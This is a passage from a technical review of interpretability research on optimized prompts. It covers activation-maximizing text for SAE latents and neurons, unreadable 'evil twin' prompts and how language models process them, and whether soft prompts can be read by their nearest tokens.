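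They compared four methods on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One was BEAST, which uses no gradients and builds prompts token by token from the model's predictions. Their method, ADAPT, starts with a similar search, then alternates between gradient-guided replacements and replacements that the model considers likely. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variants of one early success can't replace all the other prompts. The table lists each head-to-head result, with the more successful method first.

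| Comparison | Latents on which the first method reached a higher activation |
|---|---|
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG beat EPO on 63% of the latents in Cardoso and colleagues' tests, while EPO beat GCG on 92% in ContextBench. Much of this reversal comes from the scoring. ContextBench discarded prompts outside its fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output, whereas Cardoso and colleagues counted activation alone. They also gave GCG six independent attempts and reported the best. EPO's six prompts tend to become variations on one another, so it had fewer independent chances to avoid getting stuck. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

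This kind of search often reaches dead ends because the gradient estimate is unreliable. When Cardoso and colleagues tested the replacement tokens that GCG shortlisted, tokens with good estimates improved the prompt only slightly more often than tokens with poor ones, although the tokens with good estimates accounted for most of the large improvements. Because of chance, runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value in the dataset.

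Cardoso and colleagues added EPO's fluency penalty to GCG on 50 latents, most of them difficult, to test directly whether the penalty steers the search away from dead ends. Stronger penalties lowered the activations, but they should have raised them if the penalty helped the search.

To test whether the penalty made prompts easier to understand, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). For GCG without a penalty, ratings correlated with activation at 0.645. Nearly all prompts that produced higher activation than the strongest dataset example were understandable. Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ did not significantly change the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG.

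This is good evidence that a high activation usually means the search has found the latent's pattern, but it has limits. Ten of the 60 latents were chosen for their high activations, which widens the range and tends to raise the correlation. The raters also saw a written explanation of each latent and its dataset examples before scoring, so they were judging whether a known pattern was visible in the prompt. That is easier than working out an unknown pattern from the prompt alone.

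The results don't show that fluency is useless either, because the raters saw only one strength of fluency penalty and no prompts from EPO. ADAPT, the best-rated method, draws many of its tokens from the model's own predictions and applies a fluency penalty late in the search. More natural text, higher activations and more varied starting points may each explain part of its success.

When the goal is to learn what a latent detects, the evidence favors searching for high activation first and adding fluency later, if at all. Fluency has to be part of the objective when searching for text that a user might write. Neither approach shows whether the highest activation is typical of the unit.

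### When the maximum represents the unit

SAE training favors latents that each represent one concept, so success with latents may not carry over to neurons. For example, the strongest responses of L10.N5 have a theme that its weaker ones lack. Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons commonly mix unrelated concepts, though several studies from late 2026 challenge this view. If a neuron does mix concepts, the text that most strongly activates it would reveal only one of them.

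*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because both can be large in many recent models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. The exact figure depends on how many weak activations the count includes. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Text optimized for such a neuron would be too narrow but would point to the right subject.

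The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested how much the weak activations matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. In the same study, AI agents described neurons, and text written from these descriptions could activate the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The strongest activations of those neurons follow the same pattern as their behavior on natural text, which is necessary for an optimized input to be representative.

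If L10.N5 behaves like these neurons, its responses below 5 may hardly affect Pythia's output, and "example" would be a fair summary of what it does. No one has shown that it behaves this way. Pythia is an older model, and the importance of weak activations varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within the same 2.9% loss. The Qwen model needed about 8% of its neurons, while the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% and the smallest 37.9%. The share fell as models grew, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. In models where more of the weaker activations matter, the maximum leaves out more of what a neuron contributes.

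The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to both Goodfire studies by pointing to the distribution of prompts, and notes that interpretability is supposed to help predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A neuron can have one main role on common text and another on text that is rare in a corpus. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes. Separate EPO runs might find such a role, but a search that always follows the highest activation could miss it every time.

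A neuron can also respond to unrelated texts while having the same effect on the output in each. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

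An optimized text for this neuron might mention only passwords or only the Gospels, and several runs might make the neuron look like a mixture of two unrelated concepts. The neuron also adds "John" when its activation is negative, so a search for the highest activation would miss this role. To find it, a researcher would also have to search for the lowest activation, and then check which words the neuron makes more likely.

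## How language models process unreadable strings

An optimizer can search for a string that makes a language model respond as if it had read an ordinary sentence, rather than one that activates a single unit. Such a string can support claims about how the model processes ordinary text only if the model processes the string in much the same way as the sentence. Otherwise, it may show little more than how the model reacts to gibberish.

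### Strings with the same effect as a sentence

*Prompts have evil twins* measures how closely two prompts agree by comparing the continuations they lead to. For a natural prompt $p^*$ and a candidate string $p$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big],$$

where $d$ is a continuation that the model writes after reading $p^*$. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every continuation the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the search only has to make a sample of the natural prompt's continuations as probable as possible:

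$$\max_p \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid p).$$

The researchers took 100 instructions, sampled 100 continuations of each from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and ran GCG, the token search described earlier. They call the resulting unreadable strings "evil twins" of the instructions.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the twin was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. The original continuations are therefore, on a geometric average, about 40 times less probable after the twin than after the instruction. These are probabilities of whole answers, in which small differences at each token multiply, so a factor of 40 does not necessarily mean a poor match. GPT-4 was given the same continuations and produced "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" as the likely prompt. Its divergence was 19.4, which makes the continuations about 270 million times less probable than after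 the instruction.

The twin is partly readable. It contains "aerate", "soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's question leaves out the number, so it is a slightly different request. Some of the English words in the twin may come from GPT-4's guess, which was the starting point for the most successful version of the search.

Twins found on Vicuna often worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave its top rating to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The surviving keywords probably explain some of this transfer, since a capable model could guess the request from "aerate soil" and "ways".

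### Signs of separate processing

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for differences between how human-written prompts, strings of five real tokens found by a gradient-guided search, and soft prompts of five trained vectors are processed inside two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. One human prompt was "X belongs to the continent of Y". One string put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" between the place and the answer.

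| Prompt type, OPT-1.3b | Facts completed correctly | Average perplexity of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 28.8% | 400 |
| Unreadable string | 46.1% | 30,300 |
| Soft prompt | 58.0% | not measured |

The optimized prompts had an advantage because the search used up to 1,000 examples of each kind of fact. A string can therefore raise the score by making the model more likely to give a common answer, as "Antarctica" may do.

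To compare how the models processed the prompts, the researchers listed the MLP neurons that each prompt activated for more than 20% of the places or people it was used with. For each pair of prompts, they calculated the percentage of neurons on either list that were on both. Across the two models, this overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same type but only 13% to 26% for prompts of different types, although they asked for the same kind of fact. A linear classifier could also use the activations in any layer to distinguish the types, even on kinds of fact that were absent from its training data.

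Kervadec and colleagues then picked out neurons that were typical of one prompt type and had a large effect on the output. The neurons typical of human prompts mostly responded to real words, while those typical of soft prompts responded to punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

This goes beyond the evidence. In OPT-1.3b, only six neurons passed the filter for human prompts and four for unreadable strings, and the researchers didn't switch any of them off. They also didn't compare the strings with natural text that isn't prose, such as code and page boilerplate. The web is full of both, so a model needs neurons for them, and a string of symbols might activate those neurons just as real code would. The overlap between prompt types also tended to be higher in the larger model, so the gap may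 narrow with size.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found a similar separation in LLaMA2-Chat-7B. They searched for 20-token strings that made the model write a chosen sentence, and plotted the model's last hidden state after each prompt. The optimized strings, natural prompts and strings of random tokens formed separate clusters. The natural prompts would probably have clustered anyway, because they all consisted of "Repeat this sentence:" and the target sentence. The gap between optimized and random strings is more informative, because it shows that the model processes the two kinds of gibberish differently. Each token in the optimized strings was also slightly easier to predict from the one before than in random strings, though much harder than in natural text.

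### What a classifier can show

Different prompts almost always produce different activations, even when the model gives the same answer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes pairs of prompts that produced identical answers and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow instead of a colon. In the three models tested, the hidden states still differed at the first, middle and last layers. A classifier that can use activations to tell two groups of new prompts apart is evidence of more than this, because it shows that the groups differ consistently. But it doesn't show that the model uses that difference.

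Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested both. They searched for evil twins on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and on a small model trained on children's stories. In each layer, they ranked the entries of the hidden state, or features, by how far the average over $N$ natural prompts differed from the average over $M$ twins:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{\text{natural}}_{i,j} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h^{\text{twin}}_{i,j}.$$

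A linear classifier that used only the top few features separated twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. It was close to chance at telling two sets of natural prompts apart and at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The second result is surprising if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should look at least as strange as the twins.

The researchers then set the top features to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this hurt predictions for twins and natural prompts about equally, and clearly more than zeroing random features did. If the model used a separate circuit for twins that included these features, predictions for twins should have suffered much more.

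The two results are consistent if later layers depend on the same features for natural prompts and twins, but at different levels. The results count against a separate circuit for twins built on these few features, but the test could have missed a circuit spread across many others. The ranking may also have selected features with large values, because $\Delta_j$ doesn't account for how much a feature normally varies, and zeroing large values could disrupt any prompt.

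Melamed and colleagues also converted the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities. In the instruction-tuned models, a twin and its natural prompt gave similar predictions in the early layers. The predictions diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Some of this late agreement results from the optimization, which targeted the output, as it did for the feature visualizations that Geirhos and colleagues traced.

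### Deleting and replacing tokens

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied what each token in a string contributes. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations, and collected 208 of them.

Their pruning test deletes tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stays the same. It shortened 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. The search always fills ten places, even when fewer tokens would be enough, so some of the digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens have no function. Such tokens made up 46.6% of what pruning removed but only 24.1% of what it kept.

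Pruning almost never removed a string's last token, which usually leads naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens within the strings never occur in the model's training corpus, but the pair formed by the string's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common there as pairs in ordinary text.

In the substitution test, the researchers replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and small sets of substitutes tended to contain related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The researchers call tokens with few, related substitutes keywords. Other tokens, called fillers, had more than 50 substitutes, often unrelated to one another, but deleting a filler still changed the continuation.

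People can partly recognize which tokens matter. The paper's four authors, who could see the continuation, marked the tokens that seemed important. These had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 35 for the rest in the paper's detailed results (its main text gives 15). This shows that experts can make sense of a string afterwards, but not that a reader could predict from the string what the model will write.

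The original Wikipedia passages responded to the tests in much the same way. Pruning shortened more than 99.5% of them and removed 61% of their tokens on average, often leaving text that reads like a telegram. Their last tokens also mattered most. This similarity is the best evidence that Pythia processes natural and unreadable text the same way. If it continues a natural passage mainly from the last word and a few keywords, it needs no special mechanism to respond to an unreadable string that contains similar words. However, the tests don't show which neurons are involved, so they can't rule out the differences that Kervadec and colleagues measured.

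Other results suggest that unreadable strings are more fragile than natural text. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single random token broke over 70% of their strings. In *Prompts have evil twins*, replacing a token with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed the output more for a twin than for its natural prompt. These findings are compatible with the pruning results. Pruning removed only about two tokens in ten across all 208 strings, so a random deletion would usually remove one that matters. The Wikipedia passages had about 39 tokens each, so they had more tokens they could lose.

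How often the strings contain removable tokens also depends on the model. Pruning shortened 86% of the strings for Pythia-12B but only 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one instruction-tuned model in the study. Findings about unnecessary tokens may therefore not apply to chat models.

### One string, token by token

One of the 208 strings reads "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively". Pythia-6.9B continues it with ", as if they were a single bird." The substitution tests used pruned strings, and this one still appears to have all ten tokens, so the continuation apparently depends on having a token in every position.

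| Token | Evidence | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| crosses, Footnote | Tokens far from the end are the easiest to replace | Unclear |
| Several | Replacing it with "Accordingly" changes nothing | Filler |
| panels, accidentally, have | "panels" and "have" are plural, like "they" in the continuation | Unclear, perhaps a plural subject |
| feather | Replacing it with "bands" turns "bird" into "band" | Keyword for the final noun |
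| 517 | Numbers often appear in large sets of substitutes | Probably filler |
| chant | People often chant as a group | Perhaps a keyword for acting as one |
| collectively | It is last, and "collectively, as if they were" is normal English | Starts the continuation |

Only the entries for "Several" and "feather" are based on tests of this string. The others are guesses from the general pattern, and further substitutions could test them.

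Substitution adds more to an explanation than pruning does. Pruning can show that a token is unnecessary, which helps a reader ignore clutter, but it leaves most of the tokens in a typical string in place. Swapping "feather" for "bands" shows what the token contributes and suggests a prediction to test, such as that "scales" would produce a fish. The model could have learned the link between feathers and birds from ordinary text, so we can learn something about ordinary use from this part of the string.

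Such clear cases are uncommon. Replacing a token changed exactly one word of the continuation only about 3% of the time. When it did, the replacement token was somewhat more likely than the original token to be closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one (59% versus 48%).

Token order matters too. When the researchers shuffled every token except the last, the model reproduced very little of the original continuation, so a list of keywords does not fully describe a string. When they shuffled pruned natural passages in the same way, the model reproduced no more of the original continuations.

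### Training on unreadable instructions

If models can extract ordinary meaning from unreadable strings, they should also be able to learn from them. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for strings that two models could translate back into a given sentence. The search started with the sentence's words in random order, mixed with special characters. They had GPT-4 shorten the 1,000 instructions in LIMA, a set of carefully written examples, and then made such a string for each shortened instruction. They left the answers readable and fine-tuned three models on the result.

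GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of a copy trained on the readable, shortened instructions. The models trained on unreadable instructions had win rates of 49.8% (Llama-3-8B), 47.1% (Gemma-2-9B) and 52.2% (Llama-3-70B), where 50% means the two versions are equally good.

Much of the models' performance comes from training on the readable answers. The next table shows average scores on MixEval, a collection of question-answering tests, and includes models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions.

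| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |

When trained with no instructions, the two smaller models came within about three points of their scores with unreadable instructions. Only the largest model gained much from the unreadable instructions, nearly 12 points.

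Duan and colleagues tested understanding more directly by making unreadable versions of short statements about invented companies and people, then asking readable questions about them. Five models that were not used in the search answered 80% of the questions correctly. They scored 98% with the natural statements and 54% with the shuffled words that the search started from, so the search adds something beyond the keywords. For simple arithmetic problems, the scores were 54% with the unreadable versions, 88% with the natural ones and 27% with the shuffled words.

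The unreadable versions still contain many of the original words, and Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they excluded those words. Their experiments show that models can recover a sentence from scrambled and cluttered keywords, a much more limited ability than understanding a private language made of symbols. The recovery depends on context. As a model read the question, its hidden states for the unreadable statement became more similar to those for the natural one, with the largest change at words related to the statement. The researchers note that the same string might behave differently from the sentence if the question were unrelated.

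### Why the strings are unreadable, and whether readability helps

The studies of internal processing used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. Several 2026 papers test newer models, but they mostly examine the prompts and their effects.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to the search objective. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a question $q$ lies behind an answer $a$ is

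$$P(q \mid a) \propto P(a \mid q)\, P(q).$$

The usual search maximizes only the first factor, how well the prompt produces the answer, and ignores the second, how probable the prompt is as text. In tests on a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on trivia questions, prompts sampled from the full product were more fluent than those from any competing method, and they made the answers only slightly less probable than the real questions did. GCG without the second factor often made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but its prompts were far less fluent.

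On this account, the oddness of the strings is weak evidence about how the model processes text. The search method seems to contribute to the oddness as well as the objective, because a version of GCG with a fluency term still produced mostly unreadable prompts when it started from random tokens.

*AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares unreadable optimized prompts to codes that work for one model, and finds that prompts closer to natural language transfer better to others. One optimized prompt for an image classifier began "hey darby pls violets" and included "adorable gorgeous", two hearts and a smiley before the class name "pug". "Adorable" and the hearts would suit the caption of a pet photograph, so this prompt may contain keywords. A substitution test could settle whether it works through such keywords or as a code specific to the model.

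Readable prompts can be just as hard to explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent instructions about tone, ritual or persona that had nothing to do with the task. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks with the best of these, compared with 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, an optimizer that is allowed to describe the task, and 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step. A description claim therefore needs testing even when the prompt is a normal sentence, because its text may not reveal why it works. Some of the gain may have come from changes in the length or format of the answers, since the model scored only 83% on grade-school arithmetic with the step-by-step request, which is low for a model of this kind.

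## Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

A fluent prompt at least gives a person something to read, even if its words don't explain why it works. A soft prompt has no words, so anyone who wants to describe one in text has to get some text out of it first. The oldest way is projection, which reads each trained vector $s_i$ as the token $v$ with the closest embedding $w_v$,

$$\mathrm{read}(s_i) = \arg\max_{v} \; \mathrm{sim}(s_i, w_v),$$

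where "sim" is usually cosine similarity or the dot product. A prompt of 20 vectors becomes a string of 20 tokens. The method needs no training and no second model, and it is still in use. *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026), for example, describes a method called PGSPT that reads soft prompts by cosine similarity.

### Early signs that the words mean something

Lester and colleagues listed the five tokens nearest to each vector in the prompts they had trained for T5 and found that the five were closely related. One vector's neighbors were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies". Another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space did not have such clusters of neighbors, so the researchers suggested that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

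Some of the words were also related to the task. The possible answers to a classification task often appeared among the neighbors. This is unsurprising when training started from the embeddings of those answers, as it did by default, but it also happened when training started from random numbers or common words. Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, often had neighbors such as "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science.

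The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem, because the neighbors of a real word's embedding also tend to form a cluster. A vector that started at a word and barely moved would therefore have clustered neighbors too. A fairer comparison would have been with the embeddings the prompts started from. The answers and topic words are harder to dismiss. But Lester and colleagues found little sense in whole prompts read in order, and they didn't report testing whether the nearest words themselves worked as a prompt.

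### How different vectors get the same reading

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and read each vector by its dot product.

| Vector | Dot product with A | Dot product with B | Reading | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 5 | 4 | A | 4 |
| (5, 0.1) | 5 | 0.1 | A | 0.1 |
| (1, 0), the token A itself | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |

A is the nearest token to all three vectors, by both cosine similarity and ordinary distance. Suppose the model uses only the second coordinate, which is 4 in the first vector, 0.1 in the second and 0 in the real token. Replacing (5, 0.1) with A then changes almost nothing, while replacing (5, 4) with A removes whatever the prompt was doing. Because the nearest token is A in both cases, a researcher can't use it to tell them apart.

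Different vectors can read as the same token even when they are all close to it. If the nearest other token to token A is at distance $d$, any vector less than $d/2$ from A is more than $d/2$ from every other token, so it reads as A under ordinary distance. Each token is therefore surrounded by a ball of vectors that share its reading, and in a real model that ball has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The dot product gives no such guarantee, because it favors long embeddings. With tokens at (1, 0) and (3, 0), the first token's embedding has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with the second, so it reads as the second token.

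### Prompts that solve one task and read as another

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether there is enough room around each word to solve a whole task. Their hypothesis is that for any model, any dataset and any text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde{S}$ satisfies

$$\big|\,\ell(\tilde{S}) - \ell(S^*)\,\big| < \Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{read}(\tilde{S}) = t.$$

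Here $\ell$ is the prompt's loss on test data, $S^*$ is the best soft prompt of the same length, and $\Delta$ is small. In other words, a nearly optimal prompt can read as any text at all, including the instructions for a different task. To find such prompts, they added a distance penalty to the usual prompt-tuning loss:

$$\min_{S} \; \ell(S) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert S - E(t) \rVert^2}{L},$$

where $E(t)$ stands for the embeddings of the target text. A larger $\gamma$ holds the prompt closer to the text and costs more accuracy. They mostly used $\gamma = 0.01$.

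The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The 62 target texts were unrelated to the five tasks; 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile. Each search started from the target text. Overlap in the table is the F1 score between the words of the reading and those of the target, and a score of 94% or more generally means that one word differs.

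| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Relative loss | Overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer a question needs) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

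On SST-2, a prompt could match an irrelevant text almost perfectly while losing only half a percentage point of accuracy. TREC is the exception, with a noticeably worse match and the largest loss, perhaps because good prompts for it are hard to learn in the first place. One SST-5 prompt that scores 50.5% reads, token for token, as a line of C++ code that keeps a number between two limits.

The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On SST-2, the penalty reduced the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 model by 1.2% and that of the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, by only 0.2%. Longer prompts also made the mismatch easier to produce. The overlap stayed below 60% with texts of four tokens but was nearly complete with texts of 14 or more.

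Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained soft prompts to have these as their nearest words. Performance fell by an average of 1.6%, about the same as the 1.4% for irrelevant texts, so being near the right words gave no advantage. They take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved".

Some of their own results suggest that this goes too far. In all five tasks, prompts held near instructions for another task lost more accuracy than prompts held near random sentences, 2.2% against 0.6% on average. If the nearby text had no influence, the two losses should be about the same, though the prompts were also usually held a little closer to the instructions. When a vector's nearest word was not its target, that word sometimes suited the task. One SST-5 prompt was supposed to end in "passive sheep". A version that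 ended in "terrible sheep", where "terrible" is one of the task's five answers, scored 53.6% instead of 51.2%.

### From "can be wrong" to "usually is"

The search in these experiments was designed to find soft prompts with a misleading reading, and it started from the misleading text. Its success supports the claim that an effective soft prompt can read as something irrelevant. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such prompts, just as the donut circuit of Geirhos and colleagues doesn't show how often feature visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading.

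Even if soft prompts with misleading nearest words are rare, they are a risk when someone has a motive to deceive. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers its nearest words, which describe the task harmlessly. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority, and customers who tried it on a few applications might not notice.

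Evidence of what usually happens when a researcher reads a soft prompt comes from prompts that nobody steered towards a particular text, such as the conciseness prompt that reads as "London". *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* also compared this prompt's effect inside Gemma 3 with that of the written instruction, "Be concise." In a middle layer, the written instruction activated 532 SAE features. The soft prompt activated only five of these, most of which respond to anomalies and noise.

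*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* gives more telling evidence from a small experiment, which trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two prompts made the model add a list of numbers and two made it multiply them, and the model gave exactly the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The addition and multiplication prompts therefore had identical readings, like (5, 4) and (5, 0.1) in the example above, although no one had tried to make them match.

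In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) reported the earlier finding that soft prompts lie apart from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may mislead. The finding seems to conflict with the waywardness results, in which effective prompts sit right beside ordinary words, but in those experiments the penalty kept the prompts there. Reading a prompt by its nearest words is a problem in either case, because the nearest word means little if it is far away, and even if it is close, the small remaining difference can account for the prompt's entire effect.

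A soft prompt can also be effective without drawing on word meanings. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that trained vectors outside the vocabulary can be very effective prompts even for untrained networks, which have not learned what any token means.

These cases don't show how often nearest-word readings fail, and the neighbors that Lester and colleagues found show that some readings do contain a clue. But a reader can't tell from the words alone whether they are a useful clue or a coincidence. For this reason, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model describe the prompt instead.

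### Training prompts to be readable

Another option is to make readability part of the training objective. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* requires a prompt to be faithful and scrutable. A prompt is faithful if its nearest tokens capture what the vectors do, which a researcher can check by comparing distances, outputs or task scores. It is scrutable if a person can understand those tokens. The paper says that ordinary soft prompts fail both requirements, and that replacing one with its nearest tokens loses all of the gain, though it gives no scores for this.

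A prompt made of real tokens is faithful by definition, so the researchers tried two methods that produce one. The first, PEZ, keeps a continuous vector but computes each gradient at the nearest token's embedding, then uses that gradient to update the vector. On BoolQ with the small T5 model, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while the best soft prompts scored 62%.

These two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model had always answered "no" without a soft prompt and always "yes" with one. The soft prompts' nearest words would fit this explanation, since they are mostly an incoherent mixture of Romanian words but "yes" appears repeatedly. If the explanation is right, the nearest words did hint at what the prompt does, and the prompt had learned very little.

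The second method, RLPrompt, trains a small network to propose tokens and rewards it for accuracy. The researchers added a penalty for high perplexity and tested the method with DistilGPT2 on SST-2, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| What the search rewarded | Accuracy | Example of a five-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy, with a small perplexity penalty | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
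| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

With 15 tokens, accuracy fell in the same way, from 78% to 69% to 50%. The paper calls this a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. The results support only the narrower claim that lowering perplexity reduced accuracy in this search. None of the prompts in the table describes the task, not even the one with the lowest perplexity, so the results include no comparison between a readable prompt and an unreadable one. The paper suggests that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. The model is also tiny by current standards and may not follow even a clear instruction.

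### New words for image models

Models that link text and images allow a cleaner test, because a single trained vector can stand for an object. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained such vectors for 40 concepts on an image generator (Stable Diffusion 2.1), an object detector and an image classifier. Each vector $v$ started from the embedding $w_a$ of an anchor word and had to stay near it:

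$$\frac{\lVert v - w_a \rVert}{\min_{b \neq a} \lVert w_b - w_a \rVert} \le \delta.$$

The denominator is the distance from the anchor to the closest other word. A limit of $\delta = 0.5$ therefore keeps the vector inside the ball described earlier, where the anchor is always the nearest word. The study trained 4,800 vectors, using ten anchors for each concept and four values of $\delta$.

Performance stopped improving at $\delta = 0.5$. A vector whose nearest word was "cat" could make Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Starting from the concept's own name worked no better than starting from an unrelated word. This search, too, determined where its vectors would lie, but it succeeded near so many unrelated words that the nearest word can't reliably indicate what such a vector does.

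Trabucco and colleagues compare the vectors to adversarial attacks on the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt. One piece of evidence is that a "sombrero" vector anchored at "strawberry" produced pictures of strawberries when the encoder stopped after its early layers. The sombrero appeared only when the later layers were included.

The other evidence comes from moving vectors between models. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models' embedding spaces, using more than 40,000 words shared by their vocabularies. Embeddings of ordinary words worked almost as well after the move, but trained vectors lost much of their performance. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024), reports that a trained vector snaps to the nearest word in the second model. The nearest word therefore indicates how the early layers, or another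 model, will treat the vector, but it leaves out the small difference that makes the vector useful in the model it was trained on.

### A case in which the nearest words partly worked

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, from September 2026, reports a more favorable result for object detection when each trained vector is replaced with its nearest text token. The main text says that this substitution "retains most of the adaptation", but the detailed results show a smaller effect.

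| Prompt | Average score, nine datasets | Lacrosse players | "wb-prova" dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 8.9 | 14.2 | 27.6 |
| Trained soft prompt | 13.1 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| Nearest text tokens | 9.9 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| Nearest image patches | 5.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

Prompting with the nearest tokens scored higher than using no prompt on six of the nine datasets, where it gave about a third of the soft prompts' gain. It scored lower than no prompt on two others, and on the last every version scored zero. Across all nine, it gave about a quarter of the gain, since (9.9 − 8.9) / (13.1 − 8.9) ≈ 0.24. Running the same prompt again usually changed a score by less than half a point, so the 3.4-point improvement on lacrosse is probably not noise.

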